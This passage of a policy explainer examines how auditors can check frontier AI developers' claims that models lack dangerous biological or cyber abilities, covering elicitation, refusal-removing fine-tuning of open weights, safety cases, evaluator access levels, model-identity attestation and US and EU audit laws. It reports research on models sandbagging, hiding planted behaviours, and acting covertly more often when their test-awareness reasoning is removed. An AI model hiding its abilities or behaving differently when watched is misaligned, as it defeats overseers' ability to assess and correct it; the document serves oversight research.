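The slope is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget. If a score rises from 40% to 43% as the budget doubles, the slope is about 10 points, far above the study's cutoff of 1 point, below which a curve counts as nearly flat. All ten models examined on AISI's hacking puzzles had slopes above 1 point at 50 million tokens.

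A flat curve also doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. If testers had counted only complete takeovers of The Last Ones, the curve would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens and then started to climb. Counting completed steps would have shown progress earlier. An auditor should ask for partial scores before accepting a flat curve as evidence of a limit.

### Whether the test matched the threat

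Even if a model did its best, the test may have used the wrong tasks. A model's failure rules out a dangerous ability only if nobody could cause the harm without the skill being tested. A model that can't carry out a whole network attack alone may still help a criminal with the one step they can't do themselves. A model that misreads photographs of cells may be good enough for someone whose colleague can read them.

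Low scores are also open to doubt because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and can perform below their true ability. Barnett and Thiergart consider this less serious for misuse than for a model acting on its own, because a human attacker benefits only from abilities that a human can draw out. That is reassuring only if the model would hold back from attackers as much as from testers. An examiner may be able to investigate this by inspecting the model's internal activity, but not from low scores alone.

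### When anyone can modify the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its safety claim has to cover every modified version someone might make. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company trained versions of the model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

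The biology results show why testing only the released model would not have been enough. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The modified version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Compared with OpenAI's o3, it did slightly better on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, worse on the others, and about the same on average on SecureBio's tests.

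The cyber version barely improved. Its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it never completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biological gain to removing the model's refusals and improving its use of web browsing. Neither change helped much in cyber, where the original model had not refused.

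OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach OpenAI's High level in either field. This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, and OpenAI had training tools that few attackers could match. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's maximum capability, because their training data were limited and their supporting software was simple. The conclusion also relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, so if OpenAI misjudged o3, it may have misjudged gpt-oss too.

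The study covered only 2025, but people can keep modifying the model as new data and tools become available. OpenAI also reasoned partly that gpt-oss added little to the open-weight models people could already download. But Wallace and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that each release in a series adds little while the series as a whole takes open models to a dangerous level.

Testers of a closed model may have an advantage over attackers if they had unrestricted access while the public had only a filtered product. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if someone steals or leaks the weights, so a safety claim that relies on it also depends on the company's security.

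### Making developers declare their assumptions

Regulators could require developers to write these assumptions down. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that a developer relying on evaluations should publish a list of its assumptions and justify each one, and that outside experts should review the justifications. For a model that already exists, the developer would have to defend at least three assumptions:

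- it has considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones
- the testers drew out enough of the model's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that if the developer can't justify these assumptions, the results support conclusions only about the tests themselves. They also say that development of a high-risk system should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger, or if reviewers don't think the assumptions are very likely to hold.

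The proposal would give auditors specific assumptions to check. When a system card reports a low score, readers have to guess why the company finds it reassuring. An auditor could easily challenge a declared assumption such as "no attacker will spend more than 10 million tokens per attempt." SB 53 doesn't require companies to list such assumptions. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, with its list of conditions that would undermine a company's justification.

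The rule about stopping development is much more contentious. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that developers may be able to justify the assumptions for misuse, provided testers have advantages that attackers lack. But in their other paper they call it "extremely likely" that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out a model's abilities. If they are right, a strict regulator would have to halt most frontier development immediately. Someone who expects a catastrophe might welcome that, but a developer would object that the rule amounts to a ban.

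The declarations would still be useful if a regulator adopted them without the automatic halt, but companies might fill them with standard paragraphs about expert consultation unless reviewers could reject vague answers. Some details would have to stay confidential, and Barnett and Thiergart would require publication only where it is safe.

### A safety case for a claim of inability

A safety case goes further than a list of assumptions, because it connects them to the evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already rely on safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model is unable to cause unacceptable cyber harm even with no safeguards. The template divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific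 enough to support with evidence. It also includes "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence.

The example below follows their template with invented figures. A company wants to release a small closed model without special cyber safeguards. It claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.

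| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| This is the easiest known route to serious cyber harm | Analysis by outside specialists and a national security agency | Attackers have an easier method that governments keep secret |
| A model that could give this help would solve some of 60 chosen puzzles | Trials in which apprentices and non-experts attempt the puzzles | The company chose puzzles that suit the model badly |
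| The model can't solve puzzles of this kind | It solved none of the 60 | With 60 puzzles, it might still solve up to about 5% of similar ones |
| The testers drew out its full ability | Large budgets, fine-tuning, complete logs and partial scores that had stopped rising | A government has better training data than the testers |
| The company will notice and stop new kinds of attack | Monitoring and a plan for withdrawing the model | The harm spreads too quickly, or the company is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product |

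An auditor can now disagree with a particular line instead of with the company's general conclusion. If the puzzles look badly chosen, the company can add others or have an independent body select them. If the budget was too small, the company can run the tests again with a larger one.

### Where the case is weakest

More tests would improve the third line but not the first, which depends on whether the company has thought of every important route to harm. Goemans and colleagues say uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for such cases. Their template assumes some claims of this kind without evidence, including the claim that it has identified every major reason why testers might underestimate a model.

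The last line is weak in a different way. Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on the company to notice such attacks after release and respond, instead of claiming that the model is incapable of them. This may be reasonable for a model that the company hosts and can switch off, but it would leave a large gap in the argument for an open-weight model.

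The template also relies on the assumption that a model that can't help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. That is usually sensible, but models have uneven abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was excellent at finding flaws and much worse at avoiding detection. Another model might fail at a beginner's task and still help an expert with a specialised one, so an auditor should look for tests of both kinds of task.

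Small doubts about each claim add up. If each of the five claims had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as either true or false and suggest probabilities as a subject for further research. The actual probabilities would be hard to estimate, and the claims are unlikely to be independent when one optimistic team has written them all.

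A company might also present a model's refusal to do something as an inability to do it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" as an example of an "intrinsic" argument, and puts refusal training under the same heading. The gpt-oss results show that the two need to be separate, and that refusal training belongs in a safeguard claim.

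Developers of the leading models can no longer make an inability case of this kind for cyber, since their models already complete attacks far beyond an apprentice's level. Anthropic's judgement that its models are below CB-2 is still an inability claim, but the second line of a biological version would be especially hard to support. Even a laboratory trial with 153 novices could not rule out that models doubled the completion rate, and a trial for CB-2 would need teams of specialists.

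A regulator could accept only as much of the claim as the evidence supports. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", in which an institution must substantiate its claim, limit how far anyone relies on it, and let others challenge and correct it. The company in the example could then say that independent testers had failed to get apprentice-level help from this version by a certain date, with the listed tools and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It would also have to say which new tools or discoveries would require another test. The regulator would demand more evidence if the potential harm were more severe or the company couldn't reverse its decision, so the same results might justify a hosted release but not publishing the weights.

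## What an auditor must be able to see

An auditor needs to see the evidence behind a claim in a safety case before challenging it, and most of that evidence is inside the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, though the developer may switch the safeguards off first. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and the ability to train it further. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and alter all of the model's internal activity.

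The table shows what each kind of access adds. A false negative here is a result that misses a real danger.

| What the auditor can see | Claim it helps to check | False negative it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Safeguard | A protection works in the test version but not in the one customers use |
| A version with safeguards off | Capability | A refusal passes for inability |
| The model's reasoning text | Capability | The model holds back and its reasoning shows it |
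| Weights and internal activity | Capability | Prompts don't bring out an ability, but further training does |
| Training records | Capability, and safeguards that rely on removing data | Nobody thought to test a subject the model had studied |
| Internal documents and staff | Process, and the evidence for the other two | The company left a worrying result out of its report |

### From the public product to the company's files

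Anyone can test the public product, but Charnock and colleagues point out that its guardrails hide the model's full ability, that usage limits may leave too few results for sound statistics, and that any warning comes after release. The public product is still the right place to test safeguards, as GAO did.

If the auditor can also test a version of the model with its safeguards turned off, they can ask both versions the same question and see whether the model refused a question it could answer. If both versions fail, the model might still have succeeded with better prompts or tools.

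Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The full reasoning can show whether a model lacked a fact, misread the question or held back on purpose. Customers may see only a summary, so the auditor has to ask the developer for the full version.

Access to the model's internals makes rare answers easier to find. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an auditor who can read those probabilities doesn't have to keep sampling until an unlikely answer appears. If a model gives a particular short answer with probability 0.002, the answer has only about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples (1 − 0.998^100), but the auditor could find it immediately from the probabilities. This is less useful for a long plan, which a model could word in many different ways.

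Permission to train the model is probably more important for auditing misuse claims. Without it, an auditor of gpt-oss might have recorded only the released model's refusals.

Training records help an auditor decide what to test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose which dual-use subjects its data included and how much of that material got past its filters. With the fullest disclosure, evaluators could run controlled searches of the data. If the records showed a large collection of virology papers, an auditor would want more evidence than a few wrong answers before accepting that the model knew little virology. The records can't replace testing, though, because a model doesn't learn everything in its training data equally well.

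Internal documents and interviews are the main evidence for a process claim. They can also show whether a company chose its most reassuring results to report. At the lowest level of disclosure, an auditor has only the company's statement about its own tests, as when OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An auditor with the full reports and transcripts could check such a statement.

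Audit reports should list the access the auditor had, because labels such as "black-box" and "grey-box" have no fixed meaning. Charnock and colleagues count seeing the model's raw token scores as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include it in black-box access, their lowest level. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses "grey-box" to mean access to the system's logs and prompts but none of the model's internals.

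### How much confidence each level warrants

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three Access Levels, which they match to the EU Code of Practice's requirement of "appropriate" access for outside evaluators:

- AL1 gives black-box access to versions with and without safeguards, the reasoning text and basic information about training. They consider it the minimum under the Code and suitable for minor updates.
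- AL2 adds further training, token probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed description of the company's own tests. It suits a model that is much more capable than the last.
- AL3 adds full access to internal activity, a breakdown of the training data and complete internal reports. It suits a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

Evaluators also need time to use this access. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 would allow more. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten working days with Opus 5.5, half the Code's figure. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

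The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues have a similar name but grade how much people can rely on an auditor's conclusion about a company. The costs in the table are the group's own rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Confidence it warrants | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, and some internal information | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
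| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, with decision records and staff interviews | The conclusion rests mainly on evidence the auditor gathered | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to every model, and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
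| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, with verified hardware and surprise inspections | The conclusion should hold even if the company tries to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and, with some investment, could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

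AAL-1 would be too weak for a claim like Anthropic's that Opus 5.5 is below the CB-2 threshold. The main risk is that testers failed to draw out an ability, and AAL-1 can miss abilities that take skill to draw out. At AAL-2, an auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and look for signs that the model was underperforming. The auditor would still have to assume that the company was not deliberately hiding evidence.

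### Experiments with different kinds of access

AISI has tested whether more access helps examiners catch sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the main exercise. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits. A second team, not knowing which models were which, had 160 person-hours to find the two underperformers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and measuring internal activity.

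The second team classified only one model correctly. It wrongly suspected all three honest models, and the only model it confidently recommended for deployment was an underperformer. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. When the team trained the model it had recommended on a single correct answer, the model improved so much that the team raised its estimate of the chance of sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis suggested that the same technique would probably have caught the other underperformer too.

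This comparison does not isolate the effect of access, because the examiners could already measure internal activity in the first phase and had more time in total by the end of the second. One team and five models are also too few to estimate how often the technique works. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform in this way may be easier to unlock than models that start sandbagging for other reasons.

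Training was better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it, because some honest models improved too. This matters less in a misuse audit, where the auditor mainly needs to know what an attacker could get from the model. The greater difficulty is that the training example only worked if it came from the kind of test on which the model was underperforming. For a weapons-related test, an expert would have to write a good answer to a dangerous question, which would create an information hazard.

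Deeper access doesn't always produce better findings. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent with various tools on 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts with an ordinary chat interface, and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. White-box tools improved the results on some models but, on average, made them slightly worse on the models most strongly trained not to confess.

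The agent often used its tools badly or followed false leads, so an auditor also needs people who can interpret what deeper access reveals. The best black-box tools needed more control over the model's input format than a chat product normally gives its customers, so these results don't show that access to the public product is enough for an audit. The results also come from fairly small models in which researchers had planted habits, and finding such a habit is a different task from measuring knowledge of weapons.

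According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise found an objective that researchers had planted in a model. This shows that examiners can do this kind of task, but four teams are too few to measure how much any one kind of access helped.

### Apollo's case and the developers' objections

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), published in May with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it has an interest in getting more access, but it gives specific evidence. When researchers removed passages in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. This required editing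 the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't allow.

Reading the reasoning text may not be enough either. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview's internal activity at a rate of 6.5%, while the model verbalized it at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to the raw reasoning text, internal activity and versions with reduced safeguards, as well as permission to train the model. It also wants them to be able to use any method the developer has for suppressing test awareness.

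Apollo's argument is about losing control of AI systems, and its figures don't show that models hide biological or cyber abilities. But its parity proposal applies just as well to misuse. Outside evaluators would get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers unless the company could show that they didn't need it. For example, if Anthropic's experts used a refusal-free model to judge CB-2, an auditor checking their judgement should have it too.

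Developers worry most about leaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. This concern is reasonable, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, that a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and that an auditor with several clients might carry knowledge from one to another. But if the company alone decides what information is necessary, it also controls which false negatives the auditor can't rule out.

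Most of the proposed remedies come from other industries. Evaluators can run tests through a restricted connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can read sensitive documents on site, use accounts that expire automatically, and accept legal penalties for leaks. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is already feasible. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can.

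The Forum also warns that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Its members can probably afford this. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws. Staff time may be harder to find, because the people who can set up secure access are often busy with the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies use standard terms instead of negotiating each contract, and appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation.

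Delay is harder to avoid. A 20-day evaluation may hold up a release, and if the developer keeps working on the model during it, the results may be for a version that nobody will use.

### Matching the tested model to the one on sale

Regulators could try to identify a model from its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined ways to catch a provider that advertises one model and serves another. It found that an auditor with a reference copy of the model can detect even small changes, such as weights compressed to save money, by comparing token probabilities. But it found no software method that works reliably against a provider determined to cheat.

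*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a method, designed for open-weight models, that needs only the model's answers. But a regulator usually has no copy of a closed model to compare those answers with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors of commercial services typically see only a fixed user interface.

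A provider might also use the substitute for only some requests. If it did so for 2% of them, 100 test requests would all go to the advertised model about 13% of the time (0.98^100). Even if some reached the substitute, the auditor would have to distinguish its answers from the advertised model's. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this problem. It also warns that honest providers may run the same model in different ways, so an auditor who compares the service with a single reference setup could mistake a legitimate difference for cheating.

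Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 record a statistical signature of the model during the audit and check the released product against it. This should catch a company that ships the wrong version by mistake, but it is less reliable if the company swaps the model deliberately.

Cryptography offers stronger evidence. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and isolates the program from the rest of the machine. A regulator could build on this as follows:

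1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string that depends on every number in the file. Changing one number produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
2. The developer loads the weights into the protected environment, and the auditor loads the test program and questions. Neither can see what the other has loaded.
3. The hardware runs the test and signs a record of the fingerprint, the program and the score. The auditor publishes this record in a public registry.
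4. After release, the regulator sends a random number to a server that runs the product. The server's protected hardware signs this number together with the fingerprint of the weights it is using. The random number shows that the reply is new and not a copy of an old one.
5. The regulator compares the two fingerprints.

Engineers call the signed statements hardware attestation. If the fingerprints match, the regulator has strong evidence that the server used the weights the auditor tested. The regulator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software that takes the fingerprint. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* therefore calls for open-source software that outsiders can inspect.

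The procedure can also raise false alarms. A company may serve a compressed copy of the audited model that behaves almost identically but has a different fingerprint. The regulator would need a list of approved copies and evidence that the auditor had tested each one or shown that it behaved like the original.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and the cost of certainty

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and then prove that a particular answer came from a model with that fingerprint. The regulator could check the proof without seeing the weights. It also wouldn't have to trust the chip, as it would with hardware attestation. But the proof would show only that the model produced the answers, not that the test included the right questions.

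These methods are not yet ready for routine audits of the largest models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves (trusted execution environments) probably need to become more efficient on large computations before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Creating a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, and a leading model performs an enormous number of calculations for each answer. Nobody appears to have published a price for proving the results of a full evaluation of such a model.

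Secure hardware is closer to practical use. Anthropic and AISI have tried it for evaluations that keep both sides' secrets, using tools from the software group OpenMined on Nvidia H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that these trials covered only small systems not in commercial use, and they place hardware attestation at AAL-4, their most distant level. For the next few audits, a regulator will probably have to combine statistical signatures with the developer's deployment records and penalties for false statements.

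### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

Even if the weights match exactly, the product may differ from the one the auditor tested. A developer can loosen a filter, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) or connect a new tool without changing the weights. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks, for example, a fingerprint of the weights may not have changed.

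Mistakes can have the same effect. Checking the weights alone would not have revealed the misconfiguration that kept AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

The developer could fingerprint the whole configuration, including the filters and their settings, the system prompt, the tools and the rules that decide which model answers a request. Those rules matter because one product may use several models. Fable 5 has sent some biology questions to a weaker model, so a regulator would need fingerprints for both models. The configuration may also differ between customers, so checking a server that handles ordinary accounts would not verify the settings for trusted ones.

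A fingerprint of everything would change with every update, even a minor one. Brundage and colleagues propose a live certificate that lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. The company would report planned changes. After a material change, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor had reviewed the change. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change for AI. A regulator could start with a short list of changes that always require a new test, such as weaker biology filters or new tools for running code.

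The comparison also covers only the systems a company declares. A developer's public product could have a matching fingerprint while the developer runs a more capable model internally or for a single customer. To find an undeclared model, an auditor would need reliable records of how the company used its computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues include such records in AAL-3, which, as of January 2026, they thought was not yet feasible.

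## Who audits, and how auditors are kept independent

Most outside examiners see only what a developer agrees to show them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, and the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model since August 2026. Most other arrangements depend on agreements or promises that a company can abandon.

| Arrangement | Who examines | Compulsory? | What they examine |
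|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A private auditor hired by the developer | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the act's main section, and internal controls |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered or state-designated private auditors | No | What the client hires them to examine |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | If the AI Office decides to evaluate | Compliance or systemic risk, with access to the model |
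| UK AISI and US CAISI | Government scientists | No | Capabilities and safeguards, by agreement |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor for each company | No | Internal controls |

### What an Illinois auditor must report

The Illinois audit covers compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10 of the act, which requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, report on new models, send the state summaries on internal use, and make no false statements about risk. Cooley and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, both describe the audit as covering the whole act. The act's text is narrower, because the duties to report safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections.

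The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor's report to include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest
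- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The act doesn't require the auditor to give an opinion on whether a model is safe, repeat a biology or cyber test, or judge whether the company's tests were good enough.

An audit could still examine whether a test result is true, because Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor reporting on compliance with the section would have to consider this ban, and could ask whether the evidence supports a claim that a model stayed below a threshold. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer relied on a test that most experts considered adequate, and the test missed a dangerous ability, the claim would be false but the developer might still have complied.

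The act also leaves unclear whether the auditor could insist on testing the model. It grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and it specifically mentions unredacted documents but does not mention models. An auditor could argue that nobody can check a statement about a model without using the model. The developer could reply that a compliance audit needs only records.

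State officials will see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either office asks for the full report, the developer may still redact it. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected that officials might sometimes get one. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted report on request.

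### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

A 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the late start would give a young audit industry time to grow. A later analysis by the committee lists the removal of these audits among the changes the bill's supporters made to address opposition.

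Instead, Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California from 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to a summary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

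SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO). To become one, an auditor must show the agency its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable tests. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

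The law gives companies one reason to buy an audit anyway. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that this could make voluntary audits necessary in practice. It had welcomed the removal in August of a proposed state commission and of provisions for the state to develop safety standards.

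AB 1405 may not apply to some of the most useful outside work. The law covers audits of controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. METR's study of whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research probably wouldn't count, because METR said it was not verifying compliance. A biology lab that only measured a model's abilities might also fall outside the law and its independence rules.

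The state had until 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs, but California's *Executive Order N-9-26* moved the deadline to 1 May 2027. The agency must also set up the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. Until then, there will be no state-designated IVOs for developers to hire.

### Governments that test models themselves

The European Commission has the strongest testing power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers also cover developers that did not sign the Code of Practice.

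An AI Office evaluation could test whether a claim is true, which the Illinois act doesn't explicitly require its auditors to do. If a company reported that expert testers had found its model gave no serious help with biological misuse, the office could repeat the tests with different experts. But the office doesn't have to evaluate every model, so most claims may go unchecked.

AISI and CAISI have tested more frontier models than any other public bodies, but they need the developers' cooperation. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), a commentary from May, points out that CAISI works through voluntary agreements and argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. This criticism is fair when a company ignores a bad result, but less so when it wants to fix its product. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their safeguards after government testers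 found flaws.

President Trump has since signed an executive order on evaluating frontier models' cyber abilities, but it too is voluntary. According to a briefing about the Illinois law published on Mondaq, the order sets no computing threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

Developers don't pay government testers' salaries, which removes one conflict of interest, but the testers still depend on developers for access to models. A company embarrassed by an agency's findings may be slower to share its next model, unless the law gives the agency a right to see it.

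### Promises to let auditors in

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Chief executive Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

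An embedded evaluator could solve some problems that an auditor who visits once a year can't. If she is in the building when the biologists finish a session, she can read their notes before anyone summarises them. She can also see which planned tests the company abandoned, and whether it retested after a late change to the filters. The delay before release might also be shorter, because she would already know the systems.

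An evaluator who works on site at a company might come to like the people there, or to share their view that a deadline matters more than another week of tests. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would a second team that never works on site. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The signatories also want companies to admit several evaluation groups.

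The September promises specify few of these terms. A company could meet the wording by hosting one friendly evaluator on site with no right to publish. No embedded evaluator appears to have published a report on a biological or cyber misuse claim yet. In his executive order, Newsom asked for advice on requiring this arrangement, with IVOs working on site at every large frontier developer.

### California's November recommendations

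The state report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* came out on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The governor's office says in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

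Auditors could then judge the company against a standard it had not written itself, and might find that it had followed its own framework perfectly but still done too little testing.

The state would also license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters reports that the experts want California to consider assigning auditors to companies, so that developers would no longer hire their own. Regulators would see the auditors' findings without redactions, unlike in Illinois. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service, but it would also make extra audits more expensive for companies willing to do more than the minimum.

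California has not enacted any of this. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down models, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention audits. U.S. Representative Ted Lieu called in September for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, which would require compliance audits nationally. If Congress passed it first, its limits on new state duties could block much of California's plan.

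### Auditors who want to be invited back

In October, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which might otherwise stop working with them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators. She told Jefferson Public Radio that she wonders what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

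This pressure can affect a report without anyone lying. An auditor might describe a weakness as "an area for further work", accept a shorter test than she wanted, or leave a doubtful result out of the summary. Each choice could be defensible on its own. Readers would see a reassuring report and could not tell how a less dependent auditor would have written it.

Illinois and California both ban payment that depends on the result of an audit. This stops a company from promising an auditor a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. Illinois also bans financial interests between auditor and developer, but it is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count as one. Neither state requires a company to keep an auditor for a minimum period or explain why it changed auditors.

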